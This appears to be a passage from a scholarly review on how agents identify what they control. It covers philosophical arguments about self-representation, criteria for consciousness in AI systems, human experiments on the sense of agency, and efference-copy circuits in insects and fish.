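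Anderson and Perlis also argue that an agent needs some way of telling itself apart from others. A team of rescue robots, for example, might share all their perceptions and beliefs. A train is approaching one robot, and a tiger is near another, which must keep still. If the robots mixed up whose belief was whose, the first might keep still and be crushed by the train, while the second might run and be mauled by the tiger. Any agent that should respond differently to the same news about itself and about others needs to register the difference. This argument is strong, but it doesn't show that the agent must represent itself. Anderson and Perlis recommend a separate label for each robot as an elegant solution, but allow that there are others. A designer could instead connect each robot's own train detector directly to its wheels and send its teammates' reports somewhere else.

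Even an explicit label may not represent the agent. Suppose a program playing the four-square game attaches the label "mine" to A. When it decides to move "mine" upwards, A goes up, so the label has the right effect on action. But the label stands for a white square on a screen, not for the program. It is more like a person's thought "that's my pen" than the thought "that's me". To play well, a program could need a label for the square it controls without needing one for itself.

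### Immunity to error through misidentification

When a sensor in JP-B4's arm reports a bent elbow, the robot doesn't have to work out whose elbow is bent, because the sensor can report on only one body. People seem to know some things about themselves in a similar way. *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* traces interest in this to two examples from Ludwig Wittgenstein. After an accident, a man who feels pain in his arm might mistake his neighbour's broken arm for his own. But if he says he has a toothache, it makes no sense to ask whether he is sure that he is the one in pain.

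The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker turned this contrast into a definition in 1968. A statement that someone has a property is open to error through misidentification if the speaker could know that somebody has the property and be wrong only about who. The man who says "My arm is broken" after looking could make this mistake. If he feels a toothache and says "I have a toothache," he can't make it, so that statement is immune. Shoemaker credited the idea to Wittgenstein, but Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that Wittgenstein's work doesn't contain it.

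Gareth Evans's "Self-identification" extends the point from sensations to the body and its position. A woman who feels that her legs are crossed knows this about herself without having to work out whose legs they are. The paper appears alongside Shoemaker's in the collection *Self-Reference and Self-Awareness*.

Moving a hand involves no search through the available hands, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that agents must identify themselves before they can act. That view also risks an infinite regress, which Anderson and Perlis describe. To conclude "I am the person in the checked shirt", a thinker must already have some way of thinking about herself to connect with the shirt. If she got that from an earlier identification, the earlier one would have needed another before it. So she must have some information about herself that doesn't depend on identifying anyone.

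The four-square game involves both kinds of knowledge. When the player presses a key, she doesn't have to find the finger that is pressing it, and if she feels herself press, she has no reason to wonder who pressed it. But her belief "I am moving square A" can be wrong in two ways. She may have the wrong square, or she may be watching a square that somebody else is moving. A child holding an unplugged controller while his older brother plays makes the second mistake when he sees that someone is moving the figure and thinks it is him.

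A player has to identify a cursor or a square to steer it, but she can normally move her own hand without identifying it because she feels where it is. Even her hand can require identification if she has to guide it by sight. Suppose she can see it only on a monitor, next to three other hands in identical gloves. She can still move it without identifying anything, but to guide it to a button that she can see only on the monitor, she has to find out which image is hers. She can't feel where a cursor is. Once she has identified it, she can follow it with her eyes, but she is still relying on an identification that may have been wrong.

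Defenders of self-representation rightly reply that immunity shows only that an agent can do without a step of identification, not that it can do without a representation of itself. The man with a toothache uses the word "I" without first identifying who is in pain. Likewise, JP-B4's joint sensors automatically file their readings under "JP-B4", so the robot has an explicit marker for itself that it never had to work out. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* defends a strong version of this view, in which self-representations are a special kind of representation with a special role in the language of thought. To answer the defenders, a critic has to show that an agent can act without such a marker.

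### Thoughts that leave the thinker out

Perry's 1986 essay "Thought without Representation" distinguishes what a thought is about from what it concerns. Someone who looks out of the window and thinks "It's raining" need not be thinking about any particular place, but the thought concerns the place where they are, because it is true only if it is raining there. "There's a cup within reach" could concern the thinker in the same way. Esnaola argues that philosophers have misread the essay by assuming that a thought cannot both be about something and concern it, and that on Perry's view, what a thought concerns helps to determine whether it is true even when the thought doesn't represent it. If the thinker's arm is too short, "There's a cup within reach" is false, even though nothing in the thought stands for the thinker.

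Many readers took Perry's supermarket story to mean that action requires a sort of inner word "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry denies that he ever claimed this. He meant that indexicals are essential, or at least very useful, for conveying certain information. In his example, Jane tells her office-mate Fred that a meeting starts at noon. Then she looks at her watch, says that it starts now and rushes off. The word "now" lets Fred understand why she is leaving, but she didn't need an inner "now" to leave.

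In Perry's example, a waiter puts a full mug of beer in front of him. By seeing the mug, he also learns something about himself, that he has a beer in front of him. He reaches out, and the movement brings the beer to his own lips. Anyone with arms could make the same movement in the same position and drink their own beer. Perry points out that this is efficient for evolution, because one design works for millions of creatures that have to act in different places. None of them needs a label for itself, because its eyes and arms are parts of the same body.

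The same account explains how a player can move her hand towards a key, and it also applies to part of the four-square game. The ideal player keeps four probabilities, one for each square, and none of them represents her. Her conclusion that A responds to the keys is about A and only concerns her. She has to learn which square the keys control, but she doesn't need to represent who is controlling it, because she can reach only one keyboard.

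In the game with two keyboards, the player has to connect one of the numbers with herself, because the manual describes both keyboards in the same impersonal way. The rescue robots face the same problem with their shared beliefs. An agent can act without representing itself as long as everything it learns comes from its own position, but not when information about it arrives in the same form as information about others, as it does through names, maps and mirrors. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, discusses a soldier who performs heroic deeds in battle and then gets amnesia from an injury. He could still pick up a glass and drink from it. But if he read that the hero should come forward to collect a medal, he wouldn't, because he wouldn't know that he was the hero.

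### Companies that act

In *Acting Without Me*, Cappelen and Dever use the example of companies to argue that first-person states are not essential to explaining action. Apple announces a new phone because it wants a larger market share and believes the announcement will help. It has acted, but we have no reason to credit it with first-person thoughts. If companies can act without such thoughts, action in general doesn't require them.

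They test this against several accounts of first-person thought. One, inspired by Evans, holds that such thought organises the world around the thinker's own location, but it is unclear whether Apple has a location. Another holds that it connects the agent's body with the things it acts on, as when someone using a fax machine needs to know where the buttons are relative to their fingers, but Apple has no body in the ordinary sense. A third ties first-person thought to inner sources of information, such as the feeling of one's own limbs, which make it immune to error. Apple may have its own ways of finding out about its profits, but it could also read about them in the *Wall Street Journal* and still act on the news.

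One objection is that only Apple's employees really act, and they have first-person thoughts. Cappelen and Dever reply that what a company does can differ from what its members want. Every board member might want to raise prices but vote to cut them, expecting hostile colleagues to vote the other way. The company would then cut prices by unanimous vote. Apple could even act with no members left, if software it had authorised bought another company once the share price fell far enough. They argue that attempts to show that companies don't really act assume the point in dispute, that real action requires first-person thought.

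A more effective reply is to grant that Apple acts and look at how it uses the newspaper. The report about Apple's profits leads to a decision only if something connects the name "Apple" with the company's own accounts and staff. If the article mentioned only "the most profitable company in California", and nobody in the office made the connection, no decision would follow. This is the same problem the shopper had, and whatever makes the connection plays the same role as JP-B4's label. Cappelen and Dever can answer that it is an ordinary connection between a name and a set of procedures, and doesn't involve a special kind of thought.

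An office could also play the four-square game. One clerk presses the keys and records each press, a second records how the squares move, and a third compares the two lists until only one square's movements match the presses. The office has found its square, though none of the clerks has thought "We are A." The third clerk must use this office's list of presses rather than the list from the office next door, but the layout of the desks can ensure that.

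Both sides can accept that an agent's information must connect to its own actions in the right way, and that this connection is faulty in someone who steers the wrong square or chases the wrong shopper. They disagree about whether the connection must be a representation. When someone moves a hand, the structure of the body seems to be enough to make the connection. A player steering a square must respond in some way to which square is hers, and an explicit marker is a convenient way to do this. She needs a marker for herself only when she has to apply an impersonal description to her own case. These examples contradict the strong claim that every agent needs an explicit marker of itself in order to act.

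### What finding yourself shows about experience

Words like "self-identification" can make an agent's ability to identify which entity it controls sound like a sign of consciousness. If it were, it might also matter for moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for its own sake. *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) distinguishes two things that people might have in mind. Pre-reflective self-awareness is part of having any experience. There is something it is like to have the experience, and the subject experiences it as its own without observing or judging itself. Reflective self-consciousness is the capacity to make up one's own mind, which includes committing to a claim, noticing when it conflicts with others, and giving it up on learning that it is wrong.

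Working out which square the keys control doesn't require pre-reflective self-awareness. The player treats all four squares as objects and infers which one is hers by comparing their movements with her key presses, whereas a person in pain doesn't compare candidates to discover that the pain is hers. A short program that updates four probabilities could find the square, and nothing about the calculation suggests that the program has experiences. Even a fully conscious player couldn't find her square if a distractor copied all its movements.

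The ability does not amount to reflective self-consciousness either. The program's belief changes as evidence comes in, but Rousse requires a system to give up an earlier commitment because that commitment has turned out to be mistaken, and not simply move into a new state when it gets new input. The system must also be able to explain itself to others when they ask.

Different forms of self-awareness have different moral significance. Rousse argues that an artificial system with pre-reflective awareness would give people reasons to be cautious about how they treat it, while the stronger demands of moral agency would require reflective self-consciousness. Rousse also reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument that a being can suffer only if its experiences seem to it to be its own. If Metzinger is right, one kind of selfhood matters a great deal for moral status, but it differs from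 the kind that helps a player steer. A completely paralysed patient, for example, may be in terrible pain without controlling any part of her body.

Self-identification can still reasonably be treated as weak evidence of consciousness. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have drawn on theories of consciousness to list indicators for AI systems. In *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, Sanyal (2026) describes an indicator as a feature that should raise or lower our confidence that a system is conscious, without settling the matter. Sanyal writes that many of these theories, and the indicators based on them, treat agency, prediction and forms of embodiment as important background conditions. An agent looking for what it controls must separate the effects of its own actions from everything else that happens.

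Even a very simple agent can have a counterpart of one of these features. Before each move, Sanyal's own small agent uses a forward model to predict what it would sense after every available action. Sanyal matches this to the predictive-processing indicator but warns that it is only a minimal version, because the agent doesn't learn and lacks the layered predictions of the full theory. A program that used a forward model to find its square would be a similarly weak match for the indicator.

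The agent's behaviour can also mislead observers. Sanyal built three versions of the agent. The first had no simulated emotion and no feedback loop to sustain its sensory signal, the second had only the loop, and the third had the loop and simulated emotion, in the form of numbers for how pleasant and how arousing its situation was. In one test, Sanyal made each version touch a hazard, removed the hazard and recorded the actions it planned over the next 200 steps. The version with simulated emotion kept planning cautious turns for 90 steps, compared with 5 for the versions without it. Sanyal had put the emotion numbers into the formula that chose its actions, so its caution doesn't show that it was still hurting, though an observer might think so. Sanyal does not claim that any version is conscious.

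Sanyal therefore follows Butlin and colleagues in asking for evidence about a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, because developers can produce the same behaviour by other means. Sanyal also switched off the feedback loop partway through a run. The sensory signal's persistence fell by about 28% in the versions that had the loop and stayed the same in the version that didn't. This suggests that the loop helps sustain the signal, but doesn't show whether the system feels anything. The same caution applies to an agent that finds its square or passes a mirror test, since a programmer can write the required comparison into the code.

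Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) raises a different difficulty. Chatbots of the kind available in early 2024 talk fluently but have no body with which to perceive and act in a lasting world shared with others. Asking which body such a chatbot controls makes little sense, so it can neither pass nor fail a test of self-identification. Shanahan sets aside systems that use tools, so the argument doesn't cover an agent operating a computer or a game character. He doesn't conclude that people should ignore behaviour. He hopes they will reach a shared view of these systems through living with them and through research into how they work.

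The best defence of behavioural evidence is that people rely on it all the time with animals. Shanahan argues that animals differ from programs because bees, octopuses and cats share a biological heritage with humans and, like us, have bodies. If a cat learned which of four squares it was moving with its paw, the result would add a little to an already strong case that it has experiences, since it has a nervous system, a body to protect and an evolutionary history in common with ours. A program with the same score would have none of this background, so evidence that it felt anything would have to come from elsewhere.

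## Experiments with people

In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues gave 124 people a series of "self-finding" games similar to the one with four white squares. To play these games effectively, a player has to work out which of several candidates she controls. People did this almost as well as possible.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use many-layered neural networks. These algorithms excel at much more complex video games, but they were far from optimal at identifying which character they controlled. One likely reason is that a program can master a game like Freeway, where its character never changes, without having to find that character again in each round. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* cites the comparison as showing a stark difference between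 human learning and machine pattern matching, and describes a program that detects its character before learning how to move it and what the other objects do. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because it concerns algorithms that were well known in 2023. By 2026, Ziliotto and colleagues were testing agents built on vision-language models.

The dependence claim is built into the self-finding games, since a player can't do well in them without finding the right candidate. A high score doesn't settle the order claim, because the best player tests first in some games and heads straight for the goal in others. The representation claim is also hard to test with these games. De Freitas and colleagues start from the proposal that a self is a representation of one's body at a specific time and place, which one also recognises as the agent. People who find themselves quickly behave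 as one would expect from this proposal, but so would someone following a policy tree with the rule "if the left square moved, keep going right".

### Predicted and actual feedback

The comparator model is the usual explanation of how people detect control, and Gallagher used a version of it in his account of the minimal self. When a woman pushes a mouse to the left, her forward model predicts that the cursor will go left, and she then sees where it goes. The difference between the prediction and what she sees is the prediction error. If the error is close to zero, she feels that she moved the cursor, and the feeling weakens as the error grows. If the screen shows several cursors, she could identify hers as the one with the smallest error.

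*The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 23 people moved a cursor at different speeds and with different shares of control. Their sense of agency rose steeply with their share of control, while speed made no difference overall. When they had full control, though, a cursor at a quarter of the normal speed felt less controlled than one at normal speed. But a cursor that slow ends up far from where an ordinary mouse would put it, so people seem to care much more about whether the cursor follows their movements than about how far it goes.

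The comparator model works poorly when the player has no prediction yet. Someone pressing an unmarked key for the first time has no reason to expect movement to the left rather than the right. A wrong prediction causes a similar problem. In *Perception and control* (Wen, Ishii and colleagues, 2021), people used a mouse to steer a dot to a series of crosses, but the computer turned every movement through 90 degrees, so that pushing the mouse up sent the dot right in some trials and left in others. People had complete control of the dot, yet a forward model trained with an ordinary mouse would be wrong by 90 degrees every time. For a dot moving in random directions, it would also be wrong by 90 degrees on average. The average size of the error is therefore the same for both dots, but only the controlled dot's error is constant.

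The predictions presumably improved with practice in this experiment, since people touched more crosses as each trial went on. That improvement could be used to defend the model, but a player facing several candidates does not yet know which one she controls and should therefore practise on. She could instead learn a separate forward model for each candidate and keep whichever became reliable.

Wen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Control over self and others' face*, suggest that people without a clear prediction look for regularities between what they do and what they see. They point out that finding one doesn't always require a prediction. For example, a player can press an unmarked key twice, see A go left both times, and notice the pattern without having expected A to go left. She could also have used the first press to predict the result of the second, so detecting regularities and making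 predictions become hard to separate after the first few moments. The comparator model explains more convincingly how people monitor control they already have than how they find it.

### Gaining and losing control

People notice losing control much sooner than they notice gaining it. The main evidence comes from another task in the 2021 experiment by Wen and colleagues, who analysed the results of 54 of the 60 people they recruited, leaving out those who kept reporting changes that hadn't happened. Each person moved a dot with a mouse, and the computer blended the mouse's direction with that of a recorded movement. At 80% control, the mouse had a weight of 80 and the recording 20. In some trials, control started at zero and, after three to six seconds, began to rise by ten percentage points a second. In others, it started at 100% and fell at the same rate. People pressed the space bar when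 they felt a change, earning more points for a quick response and losing points for a false alarm.

On average, people reported a gain when control had risen from zero to 64.6%, but they reported a loss when it had fallen only about 25 points, from 100% to 74.6%. The time needed to press the key must account for part of each delay, but it should be about the same for gains and losses. People also gave more false alarms while waiting for a gain (19%) than while waiting for a loss (9%), so they weren't simply being more careful about reporting gains.

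The fact that people are slower to notice a gain of control than a loss doesn't by itself show that they use a different process for each. An ideal observer using Bayes' rule for both would also be slower to notice a gain. In the four-square game with reliable keys, for example, one wrong move rules a square out, while one right move is only weak evidence that the player controls it. Two processes are still a natural explanation, since people with full control have a reliable prediction and can notice when it fails, whereas people with no control have to find a pattern.

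Differences between individuals add a little support for the idea of two mechanisms. People who noticed gains early also tended to notice losses early, but the correlation was a modest 0.33. Those who noticed gains sooner also adapted faster to the dot that moved at 90 degrees to the mouse, while sensitivity to losses had no significant link with adapting. Wen and colleagues suggest that detecting control helps people learn to steer, but acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out the reverse. If they are right, the result somewhat supports a version of the dependence claim, since good steering would depend on noticing what responds. However, the experiment had only one dot, so people never had to choose between candidates. It also can't test the order claim, because the detection and steering tasks were separate.

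People also don't perceive control as a smooth scale. In *Categorical Perception of Control*, Wen, Shimazaki and colleagues (2020) had 20 people move a dot in the same way for three seconds and rate their control as none, partial or full. They said "none" half the time at 38% control and "full" half the time at 71%. In another task, they moved a dot for six seconds and said whether their control had changed. In half the trials, it rose or fell by 20 percentage points after three seconds. The 19 people included in the analysis were best at noticing changes between 40% and 60% and between 60% and 80%, around the borders between their own categories. Wen and colleagues compare this to colour perception, in which two shades are easier to tell apart if one looks blue and the other green.

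Whether people noticed a change in control also depended on its direction. They noticed a fall from 100% to 80%, but were no better than chance at noticing a rise from 80% to 100%. At lower levels of control, they could detect a rise from 20% to 40% but not a fall from 40% to 20%. An ideal observer who knew exactly how her hand had moved would easily detect the rise to 100%, because the dot would stop straying from the mouse. People seem to treat 80% as full control and stop checking. In a game with several candidates, this could lead a player to settle on a square that usually follows her and overlook one that always does, though the experiment didn't test this.

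### Noticing control without being asked

People were looking for control in all these tasks, but a second experiment in the 2020 study tested whether control affects attention when people are busy with something else. The same 20 people moved a mouse to set four circles in motion and searched for the one with a gap only on its right side. Three circles moved alike and one moved slightly differently, because the mouse had 20 points more or less control over it than over the others. An odd one out normally attracts attention, so people should find the target faster when it is the circle that moves differently.

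This advantage was larger when the circles were at 50% and 70% control than when they were at 10% and 30% or at 80% and 100%, although every pair differed by 20 percentage points. The pattern matches the categories that people used in their ratings, even though nobody had asked them to judge control. The advantage at 50% and 70% was no larger than when the mouse controlled none of the circles' directions, while the advantage for the other two pairs was smaller, so the pattern doesn't show that crossing a category border draws extra attention. Wen and colleagues conclude that control made people less likely to notice differences within a category. They add that the comparison is imperfect because the condition without control also had a lower overall level of control than the others.

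*Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing* (2011) describes a search task closer to the four-square game. One of four or six squares followed the participant's mouse, while the others followed recordings of other people doing the same search. All the squares therefore moved in similar ways, so participants couldn't find the one they controlled just by looking for human-like motion. The experimenters presented moving the mouse as an unrelated second task.

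Tasks like these are relevant to the representation claim because they test for effects of control that don't depend on a person saying "that one is mine". If such an effect appears, the brain has registered the relation between hand and square without a deliberate judgement. But defenders of the claim could say that the brain has still marked the square, while opponents could say that the square attracts attention just because it moves with the hand. Response times alone can't show which description is correct.

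### When chance looks like control

People sometimes feel that they control things they don't affect, such as a light that flashes at random. Psychologists have often attributed this feeling to an inflated belief in one's own powers. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) propose that people may instead be so sensitive to links between their actions and later events that they also detect chance links.

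In one experiment, 48 people made anticlockwise circles with one hand above a motion tracker, wearing special glasses that stopped them from seeing their hands. In each trial, they watched a dot move round a ring on a screen for two seconds, then said whether they had controlled it. They controlled the dot in half of the 300 trials, and in the other half it followed a movement from an earlier trial. If the dot left the ring, the computer repeated the trial later without asking for a judgement, so that success or failure at the movement wouldn't affect the answer.

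People claimed control in 88% of the trials in which they had it and in 36% of those in which they didn't. They were more likely to make a false claim when the dot happened to move like their hand. Yon and colleagues then compared a model in which people's judgements depend only on this resemblance with one in which people can also be biased towards claiming control before they see any evidence. The first model accounted for 66.5% of the variation between people in their tendency to claim control. The second accounted for 66.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

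This is good evidence that coincidences can produce illusions of control, but they may not fully explain them. In a separate simulation, Yon and colleagues used each person's sensitivity to resemblance to predict their answers. The simulated people also tended to claim control too often, but their bias was less than a third as large as the real people's. The experiment also made coincidences likely, because every dot moved in similar anticlockwise circles and people saw only two seconds of movement.

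A player with several candidates has more chances to mistake a distractor for the square she controls. If each of three distractors seemed controlled 36% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would seem controlled in 74% of rounds. But the player could compare the distractors with her own square and keep testing, whereas the people in this experiment saw one dot and had to answer after one short movement. Their only goals were to make the circle and answer correctly, so the experiment tests how people detect a contingency but doesn't test any of the three claims.

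### Picking out one wolf among several

*Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2014) reports an experiment in which people had to identify the entity they controlled and also pursue a goal. Sixteen volunteers saw a blue disc, called the sheep, and eight yellow discs, called wolves, that were identical except for their numbers. Each volunteer used a joystick to influence one wolf without knowing which, and had to find it and catch the sheep before the other wolves did. Three of the other wolves also chased the sheep, and four wandered at random.

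The volunteer usually had only partial control. The computer took a weighted average of the direction of her joystick and the direction chosen by a chasing program. Depending on the trial, the joystick got none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weight. The trial ended when any wolf caught the sheep. The volunteer then said which wolf she had controlled, how strongly she identified with it, and how much her actions had affected its movement.

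When volunteers named the right wolf but had lost the chase, they identified with it more strongly if they had had more control over it. When they had won, their share of control made no significant difference. Kumar and Srinivasan interpret this as a hierarchy in which people who achieve their goal base their sense of self on that success, and the match between the joystick's movements and the wolf's matters only if they fail.

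In a second experiment, 22 people played with four wolves: their own, a rival that chased the sheep, and two that wandered. The effect on identification appeared again. Kumar and Srinivasan also examined which wolf people chose when they misidentified their own, using a score that combined how often people chose a wolf with how strongly they identified with it. The rival's score was higher than the wandering wolves' when the rival had caught the sheep, but the scores did not differ significantly when the person's own wolf had caught it.

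Mistaking the rival for oneself is partly reasonable. Someone trying to catch a sheep pushes the joystick towards it, and the rival heads for it too, so the rival often moves in the same direction as the joystick even though the joystick doesn't control it. An ideal observer with little time could make the same mistake. But the rival chased the sheep whether it won or lost, so this similarity in movement doesn't easily explain why people favoured the rival only when it won.

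The result of the chase probably influenced people's answers. Kumar and Srinivasan mention an earlier experiment in which people steered a virtual boat through disturbances and reported more control when the disturbances happened to push it towards their goal. In a similar experiment, described in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), 17 students used two keys to turn a moving dot towards a square in a corner of the screen. How well they did affected their sense of agency more than the connection between their key presses and the dot. According to *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026), reaching a goal can change people's reports of agency in retrospect, though studies disagree about whether people are more sensitive to disturbances in their movements or in the results.

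A report given afterwards may differ from what the person felt while moving. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* (2026), a review, distinguishes the feeling of agency, an immediate sense of control that accompanies a movement, from the judgement of agency, a later evaluation that can be affected by what the person believes about the situation. A volunteer who was trying to catch the sheep and remembers that wolf 3 caught it has a reason to answer "3" even if she felt no connection with that wolf during the chase.

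The wolf game could, in principle, test both the order claim and the dependence claim, because players pursue a goal while they are still trying to find their own wolf. But Kumar and Srinivasan asked for an answer only at the end, so a volunteer who found her wolf in two seconds would give the same answer as one who found it just before the sheep was caught. To test the order claim, they would have needed to know when each person found her wolf and whether she was already steering towards the sheep before then.

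Winning is also weak evidence that a player had found her wolf. In the first experiment, volunteers' wolves caught the sheep in 22% of trials, slightly less than the 25% expected for each of four equally good chasers. Having more control did not significantly change this rate. With partial control, the program kept steering the wolf towards the sheep whether or not the volunteer knew it was hers. In some trials of the second experiment, people's own wolf caught the sheep, but they still named a different one as theirs. They reached the goal without correctly identifying what they controlled, but the computer may have done much of the steering, so this is not a clean counterexample to the dependence claim.

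Ziliotto and colleagues avoid the problem of late answers in their mirror test for AI agents. At every step, the agent must choose a movement and give its current answer about the colour of its own body, so researchers can compare its movements with its answers over time. This would be harder with people, since a player who has to keep saying which wolf is hers might start testing the joystick when she would otherwise have chased the sheep.

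### Exploring when in doubt

How people move can show how sure they are of their control. In the 2024 study, Wen and colleagues used a generative AI model to animate a photograph of either the volunteer or the experimenter with movements from a webcam. In the full-control condition, the face copied only the volunteer's movements. In the partial-control condition, it followed an equal mixture of the volunteer's and the experimenter's movements. Twenty students each completed 20 trials. In each trial, they moved their heads and faces freely for 20 seconds, then rated from 0 to 100 how much control they had felt and how much the face resembled their own.

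The students felt more control over the experimenter's face than over their own. They also moved more when they saw her face, and switched more between moving their heads, eyes and mouths. The computer did not give them more control over her face than over their own, so something about the faces must have changed how people moved and how they judged the result.

Wen and colleagues propose that people either exploit or explore, depending on whether they already believe they are in control. A student who sees her own face assumes it will follow her. She exploits that control with fairly limited movements and quickly notices small errors, such as the delay of about 300 milliseconds between her movement and the image. When she sees the experimenter's face, she doesn't assume this, so she explores by varying her movements more and looking for regularities. Small errors then matter less to her.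 She can switch modes as her belief changes.

This proposal fits the earlier finding that people notice a small loss of control but notice a gain only when it is large. It also resembles the trap game, in which a player who is nearly certain which square is hers should act without testing. However, an ideal player in the trap game tests because the information is worth having, whereas Wen and colleagues describe a general tendency for people to move more widely when they don't believe they are in control.

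The experiment has important limitations. Students know their own faces well, so they might simply be better at seeing errors in them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people detected more errors in their own faces or gave the same errors more weight. Curiosity about controlling another person's face might also have made people move more. The size of their movements didn't change significantly with repetition, which counts against this, but each condition had only five repeats. The other face was always the same woman's. The proposal also predicts that people with perfect control would feel more confident about their own face than about someone else's, but the delay made this impossible to test.

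Wen and colleagues use "self-identification" for the feeling "that is me", which they measured by asking about resemblance. The students felt more control over the face that looked less like theirs, so this feeling can differ from a sense of control. As for the three claims, the experiment shows that people adjust their test movements to what they believe. It can't test whether people put off a goal until they have finished exploring, because their goal was to judge their control.

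### Playing badly on purpose

Sometimes the best way to find out what you control is to stop trying. Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025), in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, studied this with 31 people in a brain scanner and 36 online. The participants played simple games alongside a fictitious partner. In one, a ball rolled down a slide behind a black box, and they had to press a button when they thought it had passed a target. They couldn't see how well they had done and received only a joint score:

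F = c × S + (1 − c) × O

F is the feedback, S is the participant's performance, O is the partner's, and c is the participant's share of control. When c was 20%, her performance determined a fifth of the feedback and her partner's determined the rest.

Many combinations of control and performance give the same feedback. Suppose a participant knows that her own performance is 80, and the feedback is 50. She might have half the control and a partner who scores 20, or a quarter of the control and a partner who scores 40. She can't find out which is right by playing well again. If she plays so badly that her performance counts as zero, the feedback drops to 10 in the first case and to 30 in the second. If her partner's performance is the same in both rounds, she can subtract the new feedback from the old and divide by 80 to find her share of control.

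Spiering and colleagues call this strategy active disambiguation. People used it when they were uncertain, and it reduced their uncertainty and helped them assign the feedback to the right causes. Each of four blocks began with 16 rounds in which people knew their share of control but had to learn how good they and their partner were. They then played four rounds alone, which showed them their own performance, and 16 more with a new partner and an unknown share of control. Playing badly in these last 16 rounds helped them work out how much they controlled. Activity in the supramarginal gyrus tracked uncertainty during and after these moves. Earlier studies had linked this part of the brain to telling one's own actions from other people's.

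Before each round, people rated their own performance, their partner's performance and their own share of control. These ratings showed that people became better at predicting the joint score than at working out its causes. Someone who overrates herself and underrates her partner can still predict the total, because the mistakes cancel out. Good predictions are therefore not enough to show that a person knows what she controls.

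The experiment comes closer than the others to testing the order claim. It includes rounds in which control is known and rounds in which it isn't, and records people's actions as well as their beliefs. People were also willing to give up a good score to learn more. But Spiering and colleagues paid a bonus for accurate ratings, so learning about control was itself a goal. If they had paid only for the joint score, players would have gained nothing from a deliberately bad round, because the best strategy would have been to play as well as possible every time, whatever their share of control.

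## Infants and other animals

A fly or a three-month-old baby can't rate its control from 0 to 100, so researchers study what its body and nerves do. Much of this research builds on the copy of the motor command in Gallagher's account of the minimal self. Biologists call it an efference copy, because efferent nerves carry commands to the muscles.

In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt in Germany and Roger Sperry in the United States independently proposed that the brain accounts for the sensory changes its own commands will cause. The idea came from a puzzle about reflexes. If the world slides to the right past a fly, the fly turns right to keep its view steady. When the fly turns left on its own, the world also slides right across its eyes, but the reflex doesn't pull it back. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes the experiments behind this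 proposal.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt turned a fly's head upside down, which reversed the direction in which it saw the world move. Once the fly started to turn, in either direction, it kept circling. If its brain simply switched off the reflex during voluntary turns, the reversal should have made no difference.

Suppose that when a fly turns left, it normally sees the world slide right by 10 units. The efference copy cancels those 10 units, leaving nothing to correct. If a gust of wind adds another 3 units, the fly corrects for only those 3. With the fly's head upside down, the same turn makes it see the world slide left by 10 units. The copy is still set to cancel movement to the right, so it adds 10 more units to the left. The reflex responds to all 20 by turning the fly further left, which starts the process again.

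Sperry produced the same circling in a swellfish by rotating one eye and covering the other. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual area of the brain, that received signals from the rotated eye. Removing other regions did not stop it. Sperry called the internal signal "corollary discharge". The term now covers any signal from the motor system that changes how the brain processes sensation, including one that only weakens the brain's response to it.

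### A circuit that doesn't search

Male field crickets sing by rubbing their forewings together. The song is louder than 100 decibels at its source, and the cricket's ears are on its front legs, so the song ought to deafen the cricket. Fukutomi and Carlson describe how the biologists James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig found out why it doesn't.

Poulet and Hedwig first recorded from hearing neurons while a cricket sang. The neurons responded to the song, but less than they did to loud sounds when the cricket was resting. Next, they removed one forewing, so that the cricket made singing movements without producing sound. Inhibitory signals still reached the hearing neurons in time with the wing, so the sound itself couldn't be causing them. Sensory feedback from the moving wing still could be, so Poulet and Hedwig cut the nerves to and from the body, except those from the ears. The cricket's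 nervous system continued to issue singing commands, and the inhibition still occurred in time with them.

The researchers then found the neuron that inhibits the cricket's hearing neurons during singing. When they activated it, the hearing neurons responded less, and when they silenced it, the inhibition disappeared. The neuron only signals that the cricket is singing and takes no part in producing the song.

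Crickets have hairs at the rear that detect moving air, and singing inhibits some of the neurons that receive signals from them. *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* reports that this inhibition occurs as the wings open, whereas the neuron that Poulet and Hedwig found fires as they close. Driving that neuron artificially had no effect on the wind-sensitive cell tested. The cricket therefore seems to use at least two independent connections, rather than one internal marker shared by all its senses, to tell self-caused sensations from others. This counts against any version of the representation claim that requires a shared marker just to make that distinction.

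A cricket doesn't have to search for the entity it controls, because its singing commands can only move its own wings, which are always the same short distance from its ears. Its nervous system can therefore have a fixed connection between those commands and its hearing, which singing disturbs.

A fixed connection has a weakness because it can rely on timing alone. Fukutomi and Carlson describe this in mormyrids, African fish that communicate with electric pulses. Researchers paralysed a fish so that it produced no pulses, though its brain still issued the commands for them. When they delivered an external pulse just after a command, a brain area that normally responds to other fish's pulses didn't respond. The circuit blocks any pulse that arrives at the right moment, regardless of its source. A circuit like this would be useless in the game with four white squares, because all four move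 when the player presses a key.

Some efference copies are more flexible. Mormyrids also use separate receptors to detect the weak electric fields of their prey. The fish's own pulse disturbs these receptors for about a tenth of a second, so blocking them after every pulse would hide a lot of prey. Curtis Bell paired the pulse command in paralysed fish with an artificial stimulus. After several minutes, the recorded neurons responded much less to the stimulus. When he removed it, they responded to the command alone, with roughly the inverse of their original response. They had received a "negative image" of what usually followed the command, which cancelled the expected sensation and left the neurons sensitive to anything else. The fish had learned that the stimulus followed their command, but they hadn't identified which of several candidates they controlled.

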